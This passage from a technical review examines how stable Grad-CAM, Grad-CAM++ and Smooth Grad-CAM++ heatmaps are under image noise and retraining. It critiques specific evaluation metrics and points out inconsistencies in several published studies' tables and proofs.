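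The solution in *COSE* works with any heatmap. It pairs consistency, the average SSIM between maps when the prediction stays the same, with sensitivity, the average of 1 − SSIM when the prediction changes. The image changes include blur, contrast, colour, flips, shifts and rotations, and the test reverses any geometric change in the map before comparing. Sensitivity also includes comparisons between the finished network and earlier stages of its training, when it gave a different answer. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two:

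COSE = 2 · consistency · sensitivity / (consistency + sensitivity)

A uniform map has a consistency of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so its combined score is 0. A method with a consistency of 0.9 and a sensitivity of 0.2 scores 0.33, while one with 0.6 on both scores 0.6. Sarkar and colleagues combine similar properties by multiplying them instead.

*COSE* reports that Grad-CAM had the best combined score, but that its maps varied too little on datasets with closely related classes. That criticism assumes that the map should change whenever the prediction does. A network that mistakes one species of gull for another may rely on the beak for both predictions, and a faithful map would then highlight the beak both times. A map that turned into random speckle whenever the prediction changed would get high sensitivity without explaining anything. The image changes also don't include random noise,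 so the score doesn't directly measure stability under input variance.

### The Explanation Reliability Index and Grad-CAM++

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose an Explanation Reliability Index (ERI) based on average rather than worst-case change. If Δ is the average distance between a map and the maps obtained after small, non-adversarial changes, then

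ERI = 1 / (1 + Δ)

The changes can affect the image, the model or the data, and the index has a separate version for each kind. Four axioms state what a reliable explanation requires:

- A1: a small perturbation of the input changes the explanation by at most a constant times its size.
- A2: when two input features become redundant, merging them before or after computing the explanation gives the same result.
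- A3: as the changes shrink to zero, for example between successive versions of a model, the index approaches 1.
- A4: a small shift in the distribution of inputs produces only a small shift in the average explanation.

Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that a constant explanation gets the maximum score of 1. Their own method, MCIR, also scores 1 in their main benchmark, because its measured change is zero by construction.

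They also give a proof that Grad-CAM++ does not generally satisfy the axioms. For A2, the proof shows only that the axiom doesn't apply. A heatmap has one value per position and no separate value for each input feature, so merging two features has no defined effect on it. Sengupta and colleagues say the requirement is not well-posed here, yet they mark it as a provable failure in their summary table.

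Grad-CAM++ can violate A1 in VGG-16 because g, the derivative of the class score with respect to one activation, can jump there. The map jumps only if g does. The argument about A1 instead concerns the term ReLU(g) in the channel weight, claiming that the term switches on or off when g crosses zero and that the map can therefore change abruptly. But ReLU is continuous at zero, so if g moves from −0.001 to 0.001, the term moves only from 0 to 0.001.

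At the last layer of ResNet-50, g is constant and the channel weight reduces to ReLU(w_k^c) / (2 + w_k^c · F_k), whose denominator is at least 2 for every channel with positive w_k^c. The feature maps change at a limited rate as the pixels change, and so does the Grad-CAM++ map for a fixed class. Rescaling preserves this unless the map is zero everywhere. So Grad-CAM++ satisfies A1 in this network, as does Smooth Grad-CAM++ in its original form, which produces the same map. The objection to A3 relies on the same supposed jump, but a trained weight passing through zero doesn't cause one either.

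For A4, Sengupta and colleagues worry that a small denominator could make a position's coefficient arbitrarily large. With the usual exponential score, the coefficient is 1/(2 + g·T_k). The channel's total activation T_k can't be negative after ReLU, so the denominator approaches zero only if g is negative. For example, g = −0.5 and T_k = 3.9 give a coefficient of 20, but the position contributes nothing because ReLU(−0.5) is zero. The problem could arise if the software used the activations from before ReLU, because T_k could then be negative while g is positive.

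The measured scores are less unfavourable than the proof. On an image test, Grad-CAM++ had an index of 0.87 under input noise and 0.77 under changes to the model. DeepLIFT, which traces contributions back to the pixels, scored 0.88 and 0.80, and the best method, integrated gradients, scored 0.94 and 0.89. Sengupta and colleagues report no score for random maps on this test, so it is unclear how bad a score of 0.87 is.

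## What perturbation tests show for unsmoothed maps

In theory, an unsmoothed heatmap gets noisier as small image noise grows, but only experiments can show whether the effect is large enough to matter. Sarkar and colleagues broadly compared unsmoothed maps under noise and rated Grad-CAM++ the most robust, but their tables are inconsistent in several places, so the ranking is weak evidence. Smaller studies suggest that a heatmap can change while the prediction stays the same, and that Grad-CAM++ maps can be very stable or very unstable depending on the network and the disturbance.

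### Six methods and eight kinds of disturbance

Sarkar and colleagues tested Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, HiResCAM, XGrad-CAM, Ablation-CAM and Eigen-CAM. They used three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, VGG-19 and Inception v3) and one vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches. They took 1,000 images from each of five datasets: two of general objects, and one each of pet breeds, cats and dogs, and skin lesions. All four networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and the paper mentions no further training. If there was none, the "predicted class" of a skin lesion would be some unrelated ImageNet category.

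The disturbances included four kinds of random noise:

- Gaussian noise, with variances of 0.0005, 0.006 and 0.01.
- Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white.
- Speckle noise, which is stronger in bright areas.
- Poisson noise, which imitates the random arrival of light at a sensor.

The other four were Gaussian blur, motion blur, JPEG compression and adversarial attacks, which are changes chosen to mislead the network.

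Consistency measures how similarly the heatmap ranks an image's regions before and after the perturbation. It is the median rank-biased overlap across images whose predicted class did not change.

For responsiveness, they trained a simple classifier to tell from the overlap alone whether the predicted class had changed. They scored it by the area under its ROC curve (AUC). If we pick one image whose prediction changed and one whose prediction did not, the AUC is the probability that the classifier tells them apart correctly. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The final score is

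robustness = consistency × responsiveness

These are the scores for ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise:

| Method | Low noise | Medium noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.435 | 0.419 | 0.419 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.390 | 0.374 | 0.374 |
| HiResCAM | 0.365 | 0.344 | 0.344 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.255 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.650 | 0.215 | 0.215 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.230 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

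The main results, which match the medium and high levels here, cover 160 combinations of network, dataset and disturbance. Grad-CAM++ ranks first in all of them, followed by Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM. The kind of disturbance makes little difference. On ResNet-50 and ImageNet, Grad-CAM's score ranges from 0.364 under adversarial attack to 0.378 under salt-and-pepper noise.

### Whether the scores show noisier maps

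The variance of the Gaussian noise rises twelvefold from the low to the medium level. If the map's noise grew in proportion, its standard deviation would rise by a factor of about 3.5. Grad-CAM's score falls, as the common claim predicts, but only by 0.016, or about 4%, which is less than the reported spread of 0.03 to 0.04 around each score.

The score also can't show whether the maps changed more. If more noise lowered a method's consistency from 0.8 to 0.6 and raised its responsiveness from 0.6 to 0.8, the product would stay at 0.48 even though the maps had become less stable. Sarkar and colleagues never tabulate consistency on its own, although it is the part of the score that matters for the claim.

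If responsiveness lies between 0.5 and 1, consistency must lie between the score and twice the score. At medium noise, that is 0.37 to 0.75 for Grad-CAM and 0.42 to 0.84 for Grad-CAM++. These ranges overlap, so Grad-CAM could be the more consistent of the two.

The same reasoning casts doubt on Sarkar and colleagues' explanation for Eigen-CAM's fall from 0.650 to 0.215. They argue that weak noise rarely changes the prediction, so a map that doesn't depend on the class gets a high score. Stronger noise changes more predictions, and Eigen-CAM scores poorly because its map doesn't change with them. Their example pictures do fit this explanation, since the Eigen-CAM maps look almost the same whether or not the prediction changes.

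But lost responsiveness can at most halve the score, by lowering the AUC from 1 to 0.5, and Eigen-CAM's score falls to a third of its value. Its consistency must therefore have fallen by at least a third, from at least 0.65 at low noise to at most 0.43 at medium noise. The paper's appendix lists Eigen-CAM among the methods with weaker consistency, which contradicts the main text. Such a fall is possible because noise can switch Eigen-CAM's leading pattern.

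### Contradictions in the tables

The scores for medium and high disturbance are identical to three decimal places for every method and every kind of disturbance. This includes JPEG compression at quality 50 and quality 10, which look clearly different. Poisson noise has no strength setting in this experiment, yet it has separate results for three levels, and Eigen-CAM's score falls from 0.755 to 0.220 between the first two.

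The weakest blur settings are also a problem. The low level of motion blur uses a kernel one pixel wide, which leaves the image unchanged. The maps should therefore be unchanged too, giving all six methods perfect consistency. No predictions change either, so an AUC cannot be computed. Yet the scores for this setting range from 0.228 for Ablation-CAM to 0.640 for Eigen-CAM.

Sarkar and colleagues also took their maps from the last block of ResNet-50, where Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and XGrad-CAM provably give the same displayed map for a given class score. The three methods should therefore score the same, but at medium Gaussian noise they score 0.374, 0.344 and 0.236. The gap between Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM is three times the gap between Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++. Different implementations could explain this, but then the scores reflect the software as much as the methods.

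Several of the supporting checks look like copies of the main results:

- Replacing the algorithm that divides the image into regions with one called SLIC lowered all 48 scores by exactly 0.001.
- An adversarially trained ResNet-50 has the same 48 average scores as the ordinary one.
- In an extra test of SmoothGrad, 11 of the 12 average scores equal those of plain Grad-CAM.

A further check compares rank-biased overlap with two other rank correlations, and the reported agreement on the order of the methods is almost perfect. But the ranks in that check don't match the scores. Under Gaussian blur, HiResCAM is ranked second with a score of 0.339 and Grad-CAM third with 0.372.

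These tables cannot all contain separate measurements. Until someone repeats the experiment, they are poor evidence for the ranking of methods or for the lack of change between medium and high noise. Even if the tables were correct, they would leave much of the common claim untested, because the strongest Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of only 0.1 and Smooth Grad-CAM++ was not tested.

### Maps that change before the prediction does

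Lee, Dam and colleagues (2025), in *ANROT-HELANet*, show Grad-CAM maps at higher noise levels for a network that learns to recognise new classes from a few examples each. They added Gaussian noise with standard deviations from 0.05 to 0.30 to photographs of a sail, a fishing reel, a dome and a piano. Most of the maps kept their peak on the main part of the object up to 0.10, but the maps of all four images shifted clearly from 0.15 upwards.

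If both papers scale pixel values from 0 to 1, the strongest noise that Sarkar and colleagues used is the highest noise level at which these maps stayed mostly stable. A test that stops there could miss most of the deterioration.

The maps seem to have shifted before the network lost accuracy. Lee and colleagues report an accuracy of 88.1% at a noise level of 0.05, 88.0% at 0.15 and 84.3% at 0.20, but a later passage contradicts this by giving a 10.2% loss at 0.15. The evidence about the maps is also limited to four images judged by eye. The network had trained on images with added noise, so a network trained without noise might produce less stable maps.

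*NoiseCAM* (2023) offers more support for the idea that maps change before the classification does. It describes a way to detect adversarial attacks by comparing Grad-CAM maps layer by layer, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps have the same pattern. Gaussian noise and attacks both changed the maps, but Gaussian noise did not easily cause a wrong classification. The method therefore flags a layer as compromised only if its map changes more than the median change under Gaussian noise.

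*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports a similar pattern for saliency maps in general. On the 10,000 small images in the CIFAR-10 test set, weak noise lowered the correlation between the maps faster than it lowered the network's accuracy. This may not carry over to CAM-style maps, whose coarse grid and summed channels can remove some of the noise.

None of these three comparisons separates meaningless noise in the map from movement that reflects a change in the class scores.

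### A test with rising noise

Zhukov, Benois-Pineau and Giot (2022), in *Evaluation of Explanation Methods of AI*, tested how Grad-CAM maps change as an image is increasingly degraded. They trained a ResNet-50 on photographs from SALICON, a dataset that also records where people look in each picture. For 50 of the images, they made copies with increasing amounts of Gaussian noise, blur, brightness change and perspective distortion. They split the copies by whether the predicted class had changed and analysed the two groups separately.

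They measured stability with the local Lipschitz estimate, which is the change in the map divided by the change in the image. They expected this ratio to stay level or fall as noise grows if the explanation method works well, and they treated a rising ratio as a fault in the method. They also measured how well each heatmap matched where people looked. They found that the two measures agreed for several kinds of degradation, and concluded that the ratio can be used in place of gaze data when none exist.

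The ratio of map change to image change can stay level or fall even as the maps get noisier. For example, if the distance between the clean and the noisy image doubles from 20 to 40 while the distance between their maps grows from 4 to 6, the ratio falls from 0.20 to 0.15, although the map has changed 50% more. At high noise the ratio is almost bound to fall, because the values in a rescaled map stay between 0 and 1, which limits the distance between two maps.

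*CF-CAM* (2025) plots the similarity of Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps against noise without such a division, but it adds the noise to the gradients instead of the images.

### Leaf images under mild changes

Some applied studies report high stability for Grad-CAM++. Sathish Kumar and Balaji (2026), in *AgroXAI*, trained a network to recognise seven plant species and tell healthy leaves from diseased ones. They then changed the test images slightly and compared the Grad-CAM++ maps before and after, reversing any shift or rotation first.

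In one test, images were altered with brightness changes, Gaussian noise, rotation and small shifts. The network kept its prediction in 97.5% of cases. Between the maps for the original and altered images, the average Pearson correlation was 0.974 and the average rank correlation was 0.961. The overlap between the most highlighted regions was 0.861, where 1 means complete overlap. The maps changed more under rotation and shifts than under brightness changes and noise.

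A second test used 42 images, three from each combination of species and health, and replaced rotation with a horizontal flip. The prediction stayed the same in all 168 cases, but the average rank correlation for Grad-CAM++ was only 0.837. That was still higher than the averages for two common methods that don't use gradients at a convolutional layer, SHAP (0.701) and LIME (0.361).

The maps change when the network's weights change, so the high correlations don't come from a fixed map. When Sathish Kumar and Balaji replaced the weights of the final classifying layer with random ones, the average correlation with the original maps fell to 0.107. Resetting the last stage of the network gave 0.379, and resetting the last two stages gave 0.132.

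The main limit of this evidence is that the input changes were mild. The Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, or about two and a half brightness steps in an 8-bit image. Its variance of 0.0001 is a fifth of the lowest level that Sarkar and colleagues used and a hundredth of the highest. The second test shifted a 384-pixel-wide image by four pixels. The study also used only one noise level, so it can't show how the maps change as the variance rises.

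Sathish Kumar and Balaji do not claim that the maps would be stable in the field, on images from other devices, or on other datasets. They also do not treat the highlighted areas as diseased tissue, because no expert had marked the lesions.

### Skin lesions from different sources

Grad-CAM++ was far less stable in Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026), *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift*. Their classifier combines a convolutional network with transformer layers and patient data. They trained it mostly on close-up images taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. Its accuracy fell from 82% to 66% when they tested it on smartphone photographs.

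The heatmap test used 16 images from each of three sources: the original test set, the smartphone photographs and a separate set of clinical photographs. It applied six changes to every image, none of them random noise. Three changes raised brightness, contrast or gamma (a setting that mainly affects mid-tones) by a factor of 1.15. The others were a slight blur, JPEG compression at quality 70, and halving the resolution before enlarging the image again.

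Their stability score is (ρ + 1)/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between the maps, averaged over the six changes. A score of 0.5 therefore means no correlation at all. Converting the average scores back to correlations makes the results easier to judge:

| Images | Grad-CAM++ score | Grad-CAM++ correlation | Integrated gradients score | Integrated gradients correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test set | 0.611 | 0.22 | 0.891 | 0.78 |
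| Smartphone photographs | 0.666 | 0.33 | 0.821 | 0.64 |
| Clinical photographs | 0.540 | 0.08 | 0.876 | 0.75 |

A Grad-CAM++ score of 0.611 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.22. Shakir and colleagues also average the two methods' scores, which gives between 0.71 and 0.75 for every source and obscures the weak result for Grad-CAM++. The scores varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of up to 0.39, so some maps must have changed little while others were almost reordered. With 16 images per source, the differences between sources are too uncertain to interpret.

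The results also suggest that a coarse map isn't automatically steadier than a detailed one such as integrated gradients, which assigns a value to every pixel. Part of the gap may arise because rank correlation is sensitive to tiny changes in near-zero cells. Changed predictions may also contribute, because each map is computed for the predicted class and the score includes images whose prediction changed.

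The test also does not measure how a heatmap changes from one device to another. That would require photographs of the same lesion taken with two devices, whereas this test applied the same artificial changes to different lesions from each source. Shakir and colleagues present the scores as descriptive only, and do not claim that a stable map means the diagnosis is correct or that the map marks the lesion. In one of their examples, the classifier mistook a melanoma for a harmless mole, yet the combined stability score was 0.899, higher than the 0.677 for a correctly classified cancer from the same source.

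Together, the leaf and skin studies show that the stability of Grad-CAM++ in one application doesn't necessarily carry over to another. The studies differ in network, images, disturbances and measure, so they can't show which factor makes the method stable.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers. Its layers update each list by mixing in information from other patches, a step called attention. The patches form a grid, so their lists can replace feature maps in a CAM-style map. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224-by-224 image gives a 14-by-14 grid.

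All six methods had higher average stability scores on the transformer, although Sarkar and colleagues describe its maps as less stable than those of the convolutional networks and advise caution with them. On ImageNet with Gaussian noise, Grad-CAM scored 0.412 on the transformer and 0.374 on ResNet-50, and Grad-CAM++ scored 0.468 and 0.419. The spread around the averages was also wider on the transformer, for instance 0.07 compared with 0.05 for Grad-CAM++. A wider spread means that stability depends more on the case, not that it is lower overall. However, these figures come from the same set of tables as the doubtful ones for ResNet-50.

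There is reason to expect some extra sensitivity, because how strongly attention mixes the patches depends on the image, and so does any gradient that passes through an attention step. Sarkar and colleagues took their maps from the start of the transformer's last block, which leaves one attention step before the class score. Noise can therefore change Grad-CAM's channel weights there, as it can in VGG-16.

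Grad-CAM++ has a further weakness in transformers. The values in a transformer's grid usually don't come from a ReLU, so a channel's total activation T_k can be negative. The coefficient 1/(2 + g·T_k) can then become very large even where the derivative g is positive. If g is 0.5, the coefficient is 20 when T_k is −3.9 and −20 when T_k is −4.1, so a slight change in the image could reverse a channel's effect on the map.

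The network in the leaf study was also a transformer, called Swin, which limits attention to small windows of the image. Sathish Kumar and Balaji's high correlations suggest that such reversals were rare in their maps, at least under weak noise (standard deviation 0.01).

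## What tests of smoothed maps have found

The most direct comparison of plain and smoothed CAM-style maps under increasing noise found no clear benefit from smoothing. But that test added noise to the gradients, not the images, so it doesn't show whether Smooth Grad-CAM++ maps are more stable when the input is noisy. Other studies have examined whether smoothing makes maps more stable when a network is retrained, and whether smoothed maps highlight the right part of an image.

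### Noise added to the gradients

He, Pan and Yao, in *CF-CAM*, trained a ResNet-50 to tell chest X-rays with tuberculosis from normal ones. They had 662 X-rays, kept a tenth for testing, and reached an accuracy of 87.8%. They computed a heatmap for each test image, then added Gaussian noise to the gradients at the last convolutional layer and computed a second heatmap to compare with the first.

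As the standard deviation of the gradient noise rose from 1 to 10, Grad-CAM++ and Smooth Grad-CAM++ declined almost identically. Their average SSIM fell from about 0.8 to 0.65, and their mean squared error rose from about 0.02 to 0.035. Grad-CAM did much worse, with an SSIM of around 0.2 and an error above 0.08 at every noise level. The method that He and colleagues propose, also called CF-CAM, did best throughout.

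The paper justifies the test on the grounds that noisy images can produce noisy gradients, and it later describes CF-CAM as consistent under input perturbations. The experiment doesn't show this, because image noise reaches the heatmap mainly through the feature maps, which stayed clean in the test. In a ResNet-50, the gradient of the class score at the output of the last block is the same for every image, so noise in an X-ray cannot change it. At a convolutional layer inside that block, each derivative can only switch between zero and a fixed value.

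The added noise was probably also much larger than the gradients. With a 7-by-7 grid, each derivative is the trained weight divided by 49. Grad-CAM's averaging reduces noise with a standard deviation of 1 to about 1/7, so a trained weight would have to be about 7 to match it. The final layer has 2,048 inputs, and weights in such layers are usually well below 1. Grad-CAM's flat curve fits this explanation, because more noise would make little difference after rescaling if the channel weights were already almost pure noise at the lowest noise level.

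Grad-CAM++ may have looked steadier simply because it drops negative derivatives. If the gradient is pure noise, Grad-CAM randomly gives about half the channels positive weights and the rest negative ones, while Grad-CAM++ gives nearly every channel a positive weight. If we leave out Grad-CAM++'s position coefficients, noise with a standard deviation of 1 produces weights that average 0.40 and vary by about 0.08. The heatmap is then close to a plain sum of the feature maps, and it stays similar from one noise sample to the next because it hardly depends on the class.

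Separate evidence suggests that Grad-CAM++ differs from Grad-CAM mainly in dropping negative gradients. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) compares the two methods on photographs that a network classified correctly with a probability above 0.5. With gradients of the probability, the average log ratio of performance was 0.24 between Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM, and 0.01 between Grad-CAM++ and a version of Grad-CAM that keeps only positive gradients. With gradients of the class score, the ratios were 0.21 and 0.06.

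CF-CAM's lead may have a similar cause. The method keeps the original gradients for the quarter of channels with the strongest activations. It groups the other channels by similarity, discards any that fit no group, and smooths the gradients within each group. A softmax then turns the averaged gradients into channel weights, which makes every weight positive. Two channels with averaged gradients of 0.001 and −0.001 would get weights that differ by only 0.2%. If the software follows the printed formula and the gradients are this small, the map barely depends on the class, and moderate gradient noise can't change it much.

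### An unreported number of copies

He and colleagues don't report how many noisy copies they used for Smooth Grad-CAM++. It took 15.46 milliseconds per image, about 14% longer than Grad-CAM++. In TorchCAM's benchmark, Smooth Grad-CAM++ with four copies took six times as long as Grad-CAM++. He and colleagues may have used very few copies or processed them at the same time. The original program by Omeiza and colleagues makes no noisy copies by default.

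Smooth Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM++ scored differently in tests that removed or restored parts of the X-rays, so their maps can't have been identical. Smooth Grad-CAM++ came fourth or fifth of seven methods on each of the four measures, scoring better than Grad-CAM++ on two and worse on the other two. Averaging derivatives usually has no effect at the last layer of a ResNet-50, so the difference suggests that the software averaged finished heatmaps, used another layer or departed from the published method in some other way.

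The effect of smoothing also depends on when the gradient noise was added. If He and colleagues added fresh noise to each copy's gradients, averaging n copies would reduce it by a factor of the square root of n, but if they added it after averaging, smoothing could not have removed it. They don't say which they did, so the result is hard to interpret even as a test of gradient noise.

Azam, Ashraf and colleagues (2026), in *EigenGradCAM with AugSmooth*, add noise at this late stage to make maps of brain scans less sensitive to small changes in the input. Their method perturbs Grad-CAM's channel weights with Gaussian noise, averages, and extracts a principal component from the weighted feature maps. If they average the weights before extracting the component, zero-mean noise cancels out, leaving only sampling error. Averaging afterwards could change the map, because extraction isn't linear.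 In either case the network processes only the original scan, so the average contains no information about how the network's activations or gradients would change on a slightly different one.

### Noise added to the images

No published study, at least on arXiv or PubMed, appears to compare a plain CAM-style map with Smooth Grad-CAM++ on images with increasing amounts of added noise. The common claim about Smooth Grad-CAM++ therefore lacks a direct test.

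Szczepankiewicz, Popowicz and colleagues (2023), in *Ground truth based comparison of saliency maps algorithms*, trained networks to detect a green square pasted into the bottom right corner of half their traffic-sign pictures. For a small convolutional network, they then added noise to the square or the background, moved the square, or enlarged it. They judged the resulting maps mainly by eye, and considered Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Smooth Grad-CAM++ less reliable than the raw pixel gradient and SmoothGrad.

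These examples don't show how the maps change as noise increases. The judgement also assumes that the network didn't use the extra green area when the square grew. The bright area in the weaker group's maps grew with the square, and Szczepankiewicz and colleagues took this as a bias towards image content, because the square had always had the same size and position in training. But a convolutional filter that responds to green can do so anywhere in the picture. If the network used the extra green area, the larger bright patch was correct.

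A proper test would add several levels of noise to the same images, keep the explained class fixed, and plot how much the plain and smoothed maps change. It would need to include both ResNet-50 and a network like VGG-16, where averaging derivatives can make a difference. It should also test derivative averaging and heatmap averaging separately, and repeat each run with new random samples to measure sampling error.

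Rescaling could still confuse the comparison, since a change in the brightest cell alters how all the others look. A possible remedy is to set the brightness scale from the 10th and 90th percentiles of values across a whole dataset instead of from each image's maximum, as Li, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2024) do in *Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps*. They designed this to make maps comparable between images, but it would also keep a single noisy cell from dimming the rest of a map.

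### Networks trained on different data

There is better evidence that smoothing makes maps more alike when the network changes. Ye and Farnia studied how the map of a fixed image changes when the training data change. Their stability error is the largest expected difference that replacing one training example can make to a map's distance from the average map over all possible training sets.

They prove an upper limit on this error for the raw pixel gradient. For SmoothGrad, the limit is multiplied by

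(C / σ)^( 1/(1 + βc) )

where C depends on the sizes of the network's weight matrices, β limits how fast the gradient of the training loss can change, and c sets the size of the training steps. The limit therefore falls as the noise scale σ rises. Doubling σ halves it at best, and if βc = 1 the reduction is 29%.

This is evidence that smoothing can help, but reducing the upper limit on the error doesn't guarantee a lower error. The proof also requires a training loss that changes smoothly with the weights. Ye and Farnia meet this requirement by assuming smooth activation functions or by averaging the loss over small random changes to the weights, so the theorem doesn't directly cover ordinary training of a ReLU network.

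A second result limits the loss of fidelity. In an image with m pixel values, a typical noisy copy lies at a distance of about σ√m from the original. If the gradient changes by at most Λ per unit of distance, the average over the copies differs from the original gradient by at most

Λ σ √m

The limit is proportional to σ, but for photographs it is very loose. With 150,528 pixel values and σ = 0.15, it is about 58Λ. Two gradients of length at most L can't be more than 2L apart, so the formula adds information only if Λ is below about L/29. In Ye and Farnia's formula, Λ is L multiplied by a sum of products of weight-matrix sizes, so a Λ that small would require unusually small weights.

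Their experiments are more informative about real networks. They trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet pictures and compared their maps of the same test images. They also compared two ready-made ResNet-50 networks with different training recipes. For smoothing, they averaged finished maps over 100 noisy copies, with σ at 15% of the pixel range. The overlap score compares the 500 brightest pixels of each map.

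| Map | What differed | SSIM, plain | SSIM, smoothed | Overlap, plain | Overlap, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel gradient | Training data | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Grad-CAM | Training data | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.110 | 0.158 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Training data | 0.874 | 0.886 | 0.127 | 0.221 |
| Pixel gradient | Training recipe | 0.150 | 0.179 | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| Grad-CAM | Training recipe | 0.729 | 0.754 | 0.070 | 0.165 |
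| Grad-CAM++ | Training recipe | 0.725 | 0.743 | 0.047 | 0.174 |

Smoothing raised the overlap in every row and the SSIM in every row except Grad-CAM with different training data. In that case, Ye and Farnia found that smoothing sometimes changed one map a great deal and left the other almost the same.

The CAM-style maps have high SSIM but low overlap. In a 224-by-224 image, 500 pixels cover only about half a cell of a 7-by-7 grid, so the overlap score mostly measures whether the two maps peak at the same spot. Two networks can produce similar blobs with peaks in different places. Smoothing brought the peaks closer together, but the average overlap still never exceeded 0.221.

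Ye and Farnia also measured the straight-line distance between the two networks' maps. It fell steadily as σ rose, while the distance from the unsmoothed maps grew, which they describe as a trade-off between stability and fidelity. Part of the fall may occur because averaging cancels gradients of opposite sign, which weakens the maps. Halving the values of two maps, for example, halves the distance between them even if their patterns differ as much as before. SSIM and overlap are less affected by this, and on those measures the benefit depended on choosing a suitable σ.

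None of these results concerns input noise, which can affect a map differently from a change in training data. For example, a linear classifier's pixel gradient is the same for every image, so input noise can't change the map, but training on different data gives the classifier new weights and therefore a new map. Ye and Farnia point out that their kind of stability doesn't imply robustness to perturbations chosen to change the map.

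### Networks with different starting weights

Networks trained on the same data produce different maps because training starts from random weights. In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023) trained 30 copies of each network and compared their maps of the same images. The 30 ResNet-18 copies had similar accuracies, between 87.4% and 89.1%, on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes.

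They measured the agreement between networks by a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the length of the average map, and the noise is the length of the map of standard deviations across the networks. A ratio below 1 means that the differences between networks outweigh what they have in common. These are the results on Imagenette:

| Map | VGG-19 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel gradient | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 |
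| Integrated gradients | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 |
| Grad-CAM, earlier layer | 0.748 | 1.171 | 1.253 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 |

Smoothing didn't help here. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, it raised the ratio for all three networks, for example from 0.744 to 0.878 for ResNet-101. Woerl and colleagues computed the smoothed maps on only 50 images and the unsmoothed ones on a tenth of the validation set, so small differences between the two sets of results mean little. Their result supports smoothing less strongly than Ye and Farnia's does, and it doesn't include a smoothed version of Grad-CAM.

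Grad-CAM at the last layer was the most stable method, but the ratio is biased in its favour. Its values can't be negative, so they don't cancel in the average as signed gradients do. If every cell were a random number drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, the average would be 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.29, giving a ratio of 1.7 even though the maps had no common pattern. Woerl and colleagues also looked at the maps and found that last-layer Grad-CAM varied less than the other methods, but still enough in some cases to suggest a different interpretation.

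Random starting weights were only one cause. When Woerl and colleagues gave all the ResNet-18 networks the same starting weights, the ratio for pixel gradients rose only from 0.694 to 0.830, because the random order of the training images still differed. They recommend averaging the maps of many networks, which addresses both causes. Averaging over 30 networks improves the ratio by a factor of about 5.5, but it requires training all 30. SmoothGrad averages over versions of the image and keeps the same network, so that network's peculiarities can remain in the averaged map.

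A steady average score can hide these differences. Ozer, Guler and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging*, trained networks to detect heart scans in which an outflow channel wrongly appears. They counted a map as correct if its peak fell in or near a box around that channel. Grad-CAM maps were correct in 54.7% of cases on average for three ResNet-50 networks and in 56.9% for EfficientNet, a network of a different design. Ozer and colleagues treat the small gap as a sign of consistency, but two networks could have the same average score even if their maps were correct on different scans.

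### Whether smoothed maps mark the right regions

Most numerical tests of Smooth Grad-CAM++ compare its maps with hand-drawn boxes or outlines. Pinciroli Vago, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing CAM Algorithms for the Identification of Salient Image Features*, used a ResNet-50 that recognises ten Christian saints in paintings. They drew boxes around symbols such as Saint Jerome's lion in 823 paintings and compared the boxes with the bright regions of four kinds of map. Their main score was intersection over union (IoU), which divides the area two regions share by the total area they cover together.

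Their formula for Smooth Grad-CAM++ averages finished heatmaps, so smoothing can change the result even in a ResNet-50. They tried noise scales (σ) of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 with 5, 10 or 25 noisy copies. The number of copies barely affected the scores, while σ had a larger effect. Individual maps may still have changed a good deal, as Bansal and colleagues found for SmoothGrad.

With σ = 1 and five copies, Smooth Grad-CAM++ was the best of the four methods at matching separate bright patches to single symbols, but the worst at covering all of a saint's symbols together. Both results occurred because it produced small, separate patches, while Grad-CAM produced broad, connected ones. Despite Sahar and colleagues' warning about lost detail, the smoothed maps picked out small objects best in this test.

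Pinciroli Vago and colleagues also drew one box around each map's whole bright area and compared it with a box around the saint. Smooth Grad-CAM++ came second:

| Method | Average IoU | Boxes with IoU above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.551 | 61.20% |
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | 0.544 | 61.18% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.529 | 59.88% |
| CAM | 0.489 | 49.70% |

The gap between CAM and Grad-CAM is suspicious because, in this network, the two maps should differ only by Grad-CAM's ReLU. If CAM keeps its negative values and the software then rescales the map to the range 0 to 1, more of the picture should be above a fixed threshold. Yet Pinciroli Vago and colleagues found smaller bright areas for CAM. The programs must have differed in some other way. Perhaps one used class scores and the other probabilities. Software differences may also explain part of the much smaller gaps between the other three methods.

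Szczepankiewicz and colleagues compared thirteen methods in a similar way. For a region of p pixels, they selected the p brightest pixels of the map and calculated the share that fell inside the region. Besides the traffic signs, they used cartoon characters whose eye colour shows whether they are heroes or villains, cropped pictures of red and green traffic lights, and 752 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects.

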